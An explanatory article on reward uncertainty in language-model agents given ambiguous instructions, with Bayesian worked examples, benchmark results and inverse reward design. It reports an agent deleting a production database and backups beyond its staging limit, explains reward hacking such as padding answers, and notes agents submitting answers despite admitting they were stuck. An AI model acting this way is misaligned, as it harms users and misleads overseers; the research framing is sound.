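# How language-model agents can act on ambiguous or incomplete instructions by keeping track of uncertainty about the reward

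## Why an instruction leaves the reward uncertain

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. A language model on its own can explain how to do it, while an agent can go to the airline's website, fill in the forms and complete the purchase.

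People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a lot open. Suppose an office worker types, "Clear out the old reports in the shared folder." The worker may want the agent to delete the reports or move them into an archive. "Old" could mean more than a year old, or that a newer version exists. The folder may also hold colleagues' reports that the worker forgot about. A careful human assistant could defend any of these readings, and they lead to different commands.

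One approach to ambiguous or incomplete requests comes from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by pursuing numerical scores. This approach treats what the user wants as an unknown reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or response by how well it serves the user. The agent or its trainers keep a probability for each candidate rule and use these probabilities to choose actions, questions and training updates.

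### Ambiguity, missing information and conflict

An instruction is underspecified if, even with the available context, it leaves open more than one materially different course of action. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request in its setting, so the same sentence can be clear in one folder and unclear in another. A note at the top of the folder, "reports go to the archive after twelve months", would settle most of the questions above. An instruction can also be underspecified without containing an obviously ambiguous word. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation.

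An ambiguous instruction has several possible meanings, while an incomplete one omits something the agent needs. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built test tasks by applying each defect in turn to a task's goal, context and constraints. One full task is to give a precise line count of a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the task is to give a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal names the file but no deliverable. A sales-report task specifies which data source is authoritative. The ambiguous version replaces that instruction with a vague mention of available sources, and the incomplete version omits the instruction.

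Missing constraints are hard to spot because the remaining request looks complete. Few people reading "clear out the old reports" would notice the absence of "but leave the finance team's files alone". In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) connect the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, with users' tendency to leave out what should stay unchanged. People in conversation rely on shared assumptions, as *ACCORD* (2026) points out, and rarely spell out the entities, constraints and steps that a request involves.

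An instruction can also leave the reward uncertain when its requirements are clear but conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines conflicting constraints as requirements that a model cannot satisfy together, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also contain at least ten. The agent doesn't know which requirement the user would give up or how much they would mind, so it is uncertain how much weight each requirement has in the reward. Conflict and ambiguity sometimes overlap. He and colleagues had their annotators revise pairs like "150–200 words" and "brief", because whether those two clash depends on what "brief" means.

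### From a sentence to a posterior

An agent chooses actions using its policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent has seen so far. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, describe how this works over an interaction. On each turn, the agent draws an action from π, given the record of the interaction and the latest observation. The user or a tool then returns a new observation, and the state of the environment changes accordingly. The agent has full access to the record but sees the underlying databases only through the tools it calls. A reward function assigns a number to the whole sequence of actions, states and observations, called a trajectory. In practice, this number often records only success or failure, which is much cruder than what a user has in mind.

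Now treat each reading of the instruction as a hypothesis *R* about the reward function. (Strictly, a reading stands for a family of reward functions, since "delete them" does not settle how bad it would be to delete the wrong one.) The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the agent considers the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability that a user with that goal would have produced the evidence *x*, here the words "clear out". Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence:

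$$P(R_i \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid R_i)\,P(R_i)}{\sum_j P(x \mid R_j)\,P(R_j)}$$

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 each for "delete" and "archive", and that 60% of users who want deletion would say "clear out", against 20% of those who want an archive. The posterior for "delete" is then 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for "archive". The agent can use the same formula to update these probabilities when the user answers a question or when it finds out what this user did with last year's reports.

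The result is only as good as the likelihoods and the list of hypotheses. If the user wants something not on the list, no amount of evidence will raise its probability above zero.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities recur throughout the subject. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one possibility is certain, and for two possibilities it peaks at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when they are equally likely. In the folder example, the prior has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the posterior 0.562, so the words "clear out" reduced the entropy by about 0.13 nats. For comparison, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that each step from a precise towards a vague instruction added about 0.31 nats to GPT-4.1's uncertainty about what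 a partner in a puzzle task was referring to.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

Entropy measures how undecided a policy is, while KL divergence measures how far it has drifted from a reference policy. For example, a reference policy that archives with probability 0.8 and deletes with probability 0.2 has an entropy of 0.500 nats. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged, but the new policy's divergence from the reference is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.832 nats. A fifty-fifty policy has more entropy (0.693 nats) but is much closer to the reference (0.223 nats). KL divergence is not symmetric, so exchanging the fifty-fifty policy and the reference changes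 0.223 to 0.193. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference.

During training, entropy regularisation adds a bonus for entropy, weighted by α, and KL regularisation subtracts a penalty for divergence, weighted by β. As a result, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring action.

### What the agent is uncertain about

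Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more evidence could remove. The rest is irreducible randomness, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard way of separating the two. Let θ range over the models that might describe the situation, and let *y* be the outcome to predict:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

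The left side is the total uncertainty about *y*. The first term on the right is the noise that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which model was correct. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. Suppose the agent is predicting whether anyone will need a report again, and it considers two models equally probable. If both models give a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it noise. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the total is still 0.693 nats, but all of it is disagreement, and a single fact could remove it.

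Estimating this split for a real language model is hard. A deployed model has one fixed set of weights, and treating those weights as the only possible model sets the second term to zero. Lin and colleagues note that missing knowledge then counts as noise.

Uncertainty about the user's wishes is also hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. Lin and colleagues classify an underspecified instruction as aleatoric, yet their remedy is to ask for clarification, which would reduce the uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Position* that the uncertainty looks irreducible at a fixed point in a conversation, because the text so far cannot settle what the user meant, but becomes reducible if the agent can ask a follow-up question. They conclude that the dichotomy does not suit interactive agents. A milder response is to state which evidence the agent could obtain and to call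 the uncertainty epistemic if that evidence would remove it. Uncertainty about whether to delete or archive is then epistemic, provided that the user knows the answer and the agent can ask. Some uncertainty will remain after the agent asks, because the user has not decided or, as Kirchhof and colleagues point out, does not have the missing information either.

What an agent is uncertain about matters at least as much as the kind of uncertainty. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, considers the request "find me a shirt". An agent may report low confidence because many similar shirts are on offer, or because the user gave no colour or size. It should proceed with care in the first case and ask the user in the second, but a single confidence score does not show which case applies.

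Uncertainty about the world includes which reports exist and whether anyone has backed them up. An agent can often resolve this without asking the user, for instance by listing a folder's contents, an example from *LHAW* (2026). But evidence about the world can also be evidence about what the user wants. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), a robot keeps a joint belief about what would count as success and where the relevant objects are. Similarly, a subfolder named "Archive 2025" in the shared folder gives the agent a place to put the reports and makes it more probable that the user meant to archive them.

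Then there is the model's uncertainty about its next word. This is easy to compute when the provider exposes the probabilities, and easy to misread. Kirchhof and colleagues write the probability of the next word *y*, given the conversation *x*, as an average over the tasks *t* that the user might have in mind:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt$$

Suppose a model gives "Deleting" and "Archiving" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word of its reply, and another time gives 0.5 each to "Deleting" and "Removing". The entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases, but the agent needs to ask the user a question only in the first, because "Deleting" and "Removing" mean the same thing here. Lin and colleagues therefore prefer to compute uncertainty across meanings rather than strings of words when correctness depends on meaning. They add that this is harder for agents, because whether two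 actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task. Their taxonomy also includes early errors that later steps build on and overconfident claims that one agent accepts from another, both of which matter in long tasks.

### Rewards that a model learns

Uncertainty about the reward also enters during training, because developers cannot write down a formula for a good response and have to learn one. Usually, judges (people or another AI model) compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, gives each response a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the judges' choices well. The common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that judges prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a response that scores 2 points higher is preferred 88% of the time. Developers then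 use reinforcement learning to shift the policy towards high-scoring responses, typically with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. However, the reward model is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons, and the optimisation favours high scores even where the estimate is too high. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. For example, if the judges slightly preferred long answers, the policy may learn to pad its responses.

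### The cost of a single best guess

An agent could skip all this and act on the most probable reading. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens when the guess is wrong. Suppose the rewards in the folder example are these:

| Action | User wants deletion | User wants an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −100 |
| Archive | 5 | 10 |

"Delete" is the more probable reading, at 0.75, and deletion is the better action under that reading, so an agent that acts only on its best guess deletes. The expected reward of deleting is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 100, or −17.5, while that of archiving is 6.25. With these numbers, the agent should delete only if it is more than about 96% sure that the user wants deletion. If the system has a recycle bin, a wrong deletion can be undone and scores 0 instead of −100. The posterior stays the same, but the expected reward of deleting rises to 7.5, so deleting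 becomes the better choice.

An incident at the company PocketOS in 2026 shows how large a loss such a table can contain. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount that an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a test copy of a live system, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. The agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups, which disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system. In their own tests, Ji and colleagues vary the reach of an action's consequences separately from how clearly the request identifies its target. If a phrase like "the old one" matches several objects, a wrong guess may do little harm in a scratch folder but can cause irreversible damage on a shared production system.

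Anwar and colleagues listed several remedies from earlier work in reinforcement learning: stopping to ask a human, acting conservatively, and using methods similar to assistance games, in which a user and an assistant share one reward function that only the user knows at the start. They were unsure how well these techniques would work for language-model agents in new situations.

Part of the difficulty is that three goals conflict. Exploration means choosing an action or a question partly for what it will reveal about the reward. Robustness means doing acceptably under all the reward functions that remain plausible. Sample efficiency means needing few human answers and judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. An agent that always archives is robust in the folder example, but after a hundred folders it may still not know whether this user prefers deletion. An agent that asks about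 every file will find out quickly but exhaust the user's patience. A similar conflict arises in training, where a penalty on uncertain rewards keeps a policy away from unfamiliar responses, even though those are often the responses on which one more human judgement would improve the reward model most.

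## How current agents behave when instructions are incomplete

In 2026 several research groups tested how agents handle incomplete instructions by taking tasks with complete instructions, removing or blurring part of each instruction, and scoring the agents against the original task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had people create the gaps by hand. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. The other three benchmarks in the table come from papers already introduced.

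The table lists both models and harnesses. A harness is the software that assembles a model's input and runs its tool calls.

| Benchmark | How the gaps arise | Models and harnesses | What the researchers score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol drafted six damaged versions of each of 48 computer tasks, and the researchers reviewed them | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Flash, and GLM-5.3, each in Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw | Finishing the original task and keeping its rules |
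| *LHAW* | Gemini 3 Flash picked out facts that matter and are hard to guess, then deleted one or two per task, giving 285 versions | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, and GPT-5.2, in the harnesses of three existing benchmarks | Success in at least one of three attempts, and partial progress |
| UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues | 32 wordings of each of 69 software maintenance tasks, with the action, the target and the stakes more or less clear | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek v4 in OpenCode; Haiku also in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini also in Codex | Changing the right object and nothing more |
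| HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues | People put three to five gaps into each of 300 coding and database tasks | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in SWE-Agent | Task success, gaps found and relevance of questions |
| Deep research, Wen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini stripped scope, technical terms or preferences from nearly 900 research questions | DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools | How well the report meets the needs in the original question |

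OpenAI and Anthropic now have stronger models than any in the table, so the rates for particular models may be out of date.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

AM-Bench gives the most detailed comparison of different kinds of gaps in instructions. Huang and colleagues ran every model in every harness three times on each version of each task, for a total of 20,160 runs. In the next table, "completed" means the agent finished the original task, and "succeeded" means it also followed the original rules.

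| Instruction | Completed | Succeeded | Asked the user | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
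| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals reduced task completion the most. Unclear context reduced it nearly as much and added the most tokens, about 67,000 on top of the roughly 107,000 that an average run used with complete instructions. Huang and colleagues think agents may have spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible data sources. When the constraints were unclear, agents usually finished the work but broke the rules while doing it.

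The zero result for missing constraints is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers removed the rule from the instruction but still scored the agent on it. In one scheduling task, they also replaced a ban on opening protected files with an invitation to use any validation material that seemed useful, so an agent that followed the new instruction could fail. With complete instructions, 98.7% of runs kept the rules. The result shows that agents did not infer rules nobody had given them, but it is weak evidence that they disregard rules in general.

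Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information in all three categories. But agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, probably because a missing goal is easier to notice. *LHAW* reports a similar pattern. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the information sometimes let them notice that something was missing.

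Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so a run in which the agent asked and then waited counts as unfinished. The completion figures for unclear goals therefore make the agents' behaviour look worse than it was. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex, it broke no rules but did not finish in 112 missing-goal runs, and it had asked for clarification in 55 of them.

To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

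$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded, and *F* is the success rate with complete instructions. With a missing goal, the agent asked in 31.8% of runs, and replacing *J* with *F* raised success among those runs by about 76 percentage points, so the overall gain is 0.318 × 0.76, or about 24 points. After this adjustment, a missing goal is a milder defect than an ambiguous one, rather than a worse one. The gain for missing constraints is only 3.2 points, mainly because agents rarely asked. The estimate favors clarification because it assumes that the answer restores everything missing and ignores rules the agent broke before asking.

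### Failing to notice, guessing, and asking the wrong question

An agent told to "clear out the old reports" may delete them without considering whether to archive them instead, as if the posterior probability that the user wants them deleted were 1. Another may write in its reasoning that the user could want them archived or deleted, then delete them anyway. A third may ask a question whose answer doesn't change the posterior, such as which folder the user means when there is only one.

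Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to sort their deep research agents' responses into three classes. "Ask" means the agent asked the user instead of answering. "Assume" means it recognised the gap in the question, stated an assumption and carried on. "Unaware" means neither its recorded reasoning nor its report showed any sign of recognising the gap. The model's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table shows results for questions from which the researchers had removed every detail they targeted, with ranges across three sets of questions.

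| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When questions lacked only one kind of detail, no agent asked for clarification in more than 9.5% of runs on any question set. Their reports were worse as a result. On one set, Tongyi DeepResearch's average score fell from 0.840 with complete questions to 0.334 with incomplete ones. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of citations that supported the text did not change significantly, but the reports often answered a different question. For example, when the surgery was removed from a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

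In three of the four conditions, scores fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it was unaware of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents recognised mainly the larger gaps, where any guess is risky, so the comparison can't show whether stating an assumption itself helps or harms. Stating an assumption also lets the reader see and correct it, which the score doesn't measure.

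Trinh and colleagues separated noticing missing information from asking about it well. Their agents could ask a tool questions, and it returned the missing fact if the question concerned one of the planted gaps and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Recall is the share of gaps the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. The benchmark's main score for asking is the harmonic mean of the two, so agents that ask about everything score low. For example, an agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

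On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the gaps, and about half of its questions were relevant. It failed mainly because it rarely noticed a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59.2%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, resolving 61.2% of the gaps, with 54.3% of its questions relevant. It also gave the clearest examples of noticing a gap and then guessing. In 45% of the failures that the researchers' AI judge classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. These patterns did not fully hold in software engineering, where only 26.3% of Claude's questions were relevant, the lowest share of the four models.

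Given all the information, the models solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved only 5–39% when they had to find the gaps and ask about them. On the software tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Part of the drop occurs because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. If an agent resolves each of four gaps with an independent probability of 0.61, it resolves all four 14% of the time, and does so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's 39% on the database tasks.

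Many of these gaps became visible only after work began. When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude's tools for inspecting the database and left it only the written request, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many gaps.

An agent that does not ask may still have detected the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mix of ambiguous and clear factual questions. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. Some of that apparent recognition is doubtful, since many models also labelled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. When the models simply had to answer, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of cases, and adding relevant passages to the prompt made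 them ask even less. Agents collect such passages as they work, so they may also ask less often, though the study tested single answers, not agents.

Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target of an action became vaguer, but the rate of asking did not rise steadily as the action itself became vaguer. They suggest that a vague target gives the agent a list of candidates to ask about, whereas a vague action gives it no specific question to ask. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe and correct when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Across all wordings, agents acted on the wrong object or did more than necessary in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted, or 27–46% of all runs.

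Higher stakes barely changed how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording placed the task on a contained system, and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system. In the folder example, by contrast, the best action depended on whether a wrong deletion could be undone. The researchers had, however, switched off the confirmation prompts that many real deployments use.

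How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking an explicit option. The difference was larger in AM-Bench, where DeepSeek v4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, averaged over the six damaged versions.

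### How much an answer recovers

In the *LHAW* experiments, agents had a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, and another language model that knew the original task and the deleted facts answered them. The cleanest comparison is on MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks, because each incomplete version corresponds to a different original. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the originals, 47% of the incomplete versions without the tool, and 78% with it. Across the five models, asking recovered between 43% and 67% of the drop in success rate caused by the deletions.

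The size of the initial drop depends partly on how the researchers selected tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus and two other models could solve with complete instructions, and half of the 100 incomplete versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial. The drop therefore measures how much harm missing information causes when it matters, not how often requests lack such information.

The benefit varied on other benchmarks. On the code-repair tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%. On the office tasks of TheAgentCompany, no model gained more than about 7 points.

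The researchers then varied how open the user seemed to questions by adding a note to the prompt. They tested this with Sonnet on MCP-Atlas, over 300 runs per note. When the note said the user was waiting in a live session to answer, Sonnet asked 266 questions, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than without the tool. With no note, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the note described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points.

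The last 80 questions added 2.3 points, while the 62 between the executive and the plain prompt added 6.6, nearly four times as much per question. Sonnet was also somewhat sensible about which questions it dropped. It asked about once per run when the missing fact was critical and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. The notes are still a crude kind of penalty, because asking a question did not lower the agent's score.

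An AI judge also looked for faults in the questions, and the most common was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 had the most runs with poorly built questions (97% of the runs in which it asked anything), yet it gained as much from asking on MCP-Atlas as any other model. Compound questions therefore seem to be a mild fault, at least when the user is a language model, for which reading them is no burden.

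### Simulated users and damaged prompts

The simulated users in these tests answer at once, know the missing fact and do not change their minds. A real user may be away, answer only half the question or not have decided yet, so the measured recoveries probably overstate how much asking would help in practice. However, the HiL-Bench tool is less helpful than a person in one respect. It replies only "irrelevant question" to anything off target, while a colleague might guess what the agent meant to ask and volunteer the right detail.

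When researchers delete a detail from a prompt, they know what is missing and can compare the same task with and without it. But this method treats the deleted detail as the only right answer. A person who leaves a detail out of a real request may not care about it, and would be happy with several outcomes that a benchmark marks as failures. Deletion can also produce a different but clear request. *LHAW* gives the example of cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request to find users, and uses an AI judge to filter out such cases.

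Wen and colleagues tried to remove details from queries in a realistic way. They collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers, who kept rewording their questions until a deep research agent gave a satisfactory report. In 176 of the pairs, the final query contained information missing from the first, most often about scope. When the team removed details from final queries in the same way, GPT-4o could barely tell the results from the researchers' real first queries, with 58% and 54% accuracy in two trials. However, three people are a small sample, and GPT-4o's difficulty telling the queries apart is only modest evidence that the edited ones are realistic.

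None of these benchmarks measures how often real requests leave out something that matters, and records of real use only partly do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. But counting questions misses the gaps that nobody noticed.

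*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares language models with the human participants in a corpus of task dialogues. The people rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on what they assumed it meant, while the models sometimes asked. Some of the ambiguities that people let pass caused confusion that they had to clear up later in the conversation.

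## Inferring a distribution over rewards from language

The Bayes' rule update from the folder example works for any number of readings. Without the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{request}) \propto P(\text{request} \mid \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})$$

Suppose a user types "Free up space on the shared drive", and the agent considers three readings:

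| Reading | Prior | Likelihood of the request | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Archive old projects | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Delete old projects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Clearing temporary files has the highest prior probability but not the highest posterior, because many users who wanted only that would have said "clear the temp files". The two readings about old projects have the same likelihood, so the request leaves the odds between them at 3 to 2. Only other evidence, such as a note in the folder or an answer from the user, can change those odds.

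The likelihoods add up to 1 here only by coincidence, because each comes from a separate distribution over everything a user with that goal might type. The request made the agent slightly more uncertain, raising the entropy from 1.030 to 1.085 nats, close to the maximum of 1.099 for three readings. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a single message can increase it by lowering the probability of the reading that had been most probable.

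The arithmetic is easy, but specifying the likelihood is hard because it requires a model of how people with a given goal speak, act or write down a reward.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. It treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, interpreted in the setting its designer had in mind. Suppose an administrator gives a clean-up agent one point per gigabyte freed and tests it on a drive that holds only temporary files. The score works well there, but it is poor evidence of what the administrator would want on a drive that also holds signed contracts.

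In their model, a trajectory ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The designer has true weights *w\** in mind, writes down proxy weights *w̃*, and checks the resulting behaviour in a training environment *M̃*. The likelihood assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in that environment, as judged by the true reward:

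$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

In this formula, β says how good the designer is at the job, and is not the weight on a KL penalty. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

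Here φ̃ is the average of the features when the agent optimises the proxy in training, and Z̃(*w*) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without dividing by Z̃(*w*), a reward that scores all behaviour highly would look well supported. Computing Z̃ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One method samples a limited set of proxies, and the other sums over trajectories, as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour.

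Their running example is a robot whose designer considered only grass and dirt, and which later encounters lava. The training map had no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same training behaviour and gets the same likelihood. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior, and the agent can detect that training gave it no information about lava.

This knowledge is no use to an agent that simply maximises expected reward, because averaging over weights gives the same plan as using the average weight. Suppose the weight on lava is +10 or −10 with equal probability, and a shortcut across one lava square saves four steps that cost 1 each. Compared with the detour, the shortcut scores +14 or −6, which averages +4, so the agent drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best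 under the worst of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The worst case for the shortcut is −6, so this agent takes the detour.

Unlike planning on averages, worst-case planning depends on where the zero point of the reward lies. If one action's features are all set to zero, it scores 0 under every set of weights, and the agent will choose it unless the alternative scores above 0 under all of them. The researchers compared three reference points. Measuring rewards relative to the average behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the best choice to vary with the situation. They also found that taking the worst weights separately at each step was more robust, since a single sample then does not have to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

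"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava, and the experiments counted how many runs entered it. In one test, the reward included a lava feature whose weight had made no difference in training. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, which imitates reward hacking. Harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers for each square. Agents that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than those that took the proxy reward literally. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

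These experiments use toy maps and simulated designers. The worst-case planner also tends to avoid anything new, whether it is lava or an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer next.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) developed that suggestion. In the paper's example, Alice adjusts the reward of a flight-booking agent until it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one. Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, not how she feels about overnight flights. So the agent offers her two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice shows that she dislikes overnight flights. In tests with simulated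 designers, agents that asked randomly chosen questions with few options behaved better in new environments than agents using the original inverse reward design method, after as few as five answers.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

People interpret each other's words in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A literal listener rules out only what the words rule out. A pragmatic listener also considers what else the speaker could have said. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use a standard model of this from cognitive science:

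$$P_{L_0}(w \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u, w)$$
$$P_{S_1}(u \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(u, w)\big)$$
$$P_{L_1}(w \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid w)\,P(w)$$

The literal listener *L*₀ keeps every possibility *w* under which the utterance *u* is true. The speaker *S*₁ tends to choose utterances with high utility *U*, given how a literal listener would interpret them. The pragmatic listener *L*₁ uses Bayes' rule to infer *w* from the speaker's choice of *u*. A literal listener who heard "Free up space on the shared drive" would keep the prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because all three jobs free up space. The posterior in the table is pragmatic, since the likelihood is lower for temporary files because a user who meant them would probably have made a clearer request.

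Sumers and colleagues distinguish instructions, which name an action, from descriptions, which give information about the reward. "Archive the 2019 projects" is an instruction. "Anything the finance team opened this year is important" is a description, and it still helps when the agent comes to a folder that nobody mentioned. How useful each kind is depends on how many decisions the listener will make alone, which the researchers call the horizon *H*:

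$$U = \tfrac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{H}\big)\,U_{\text{future}}$$

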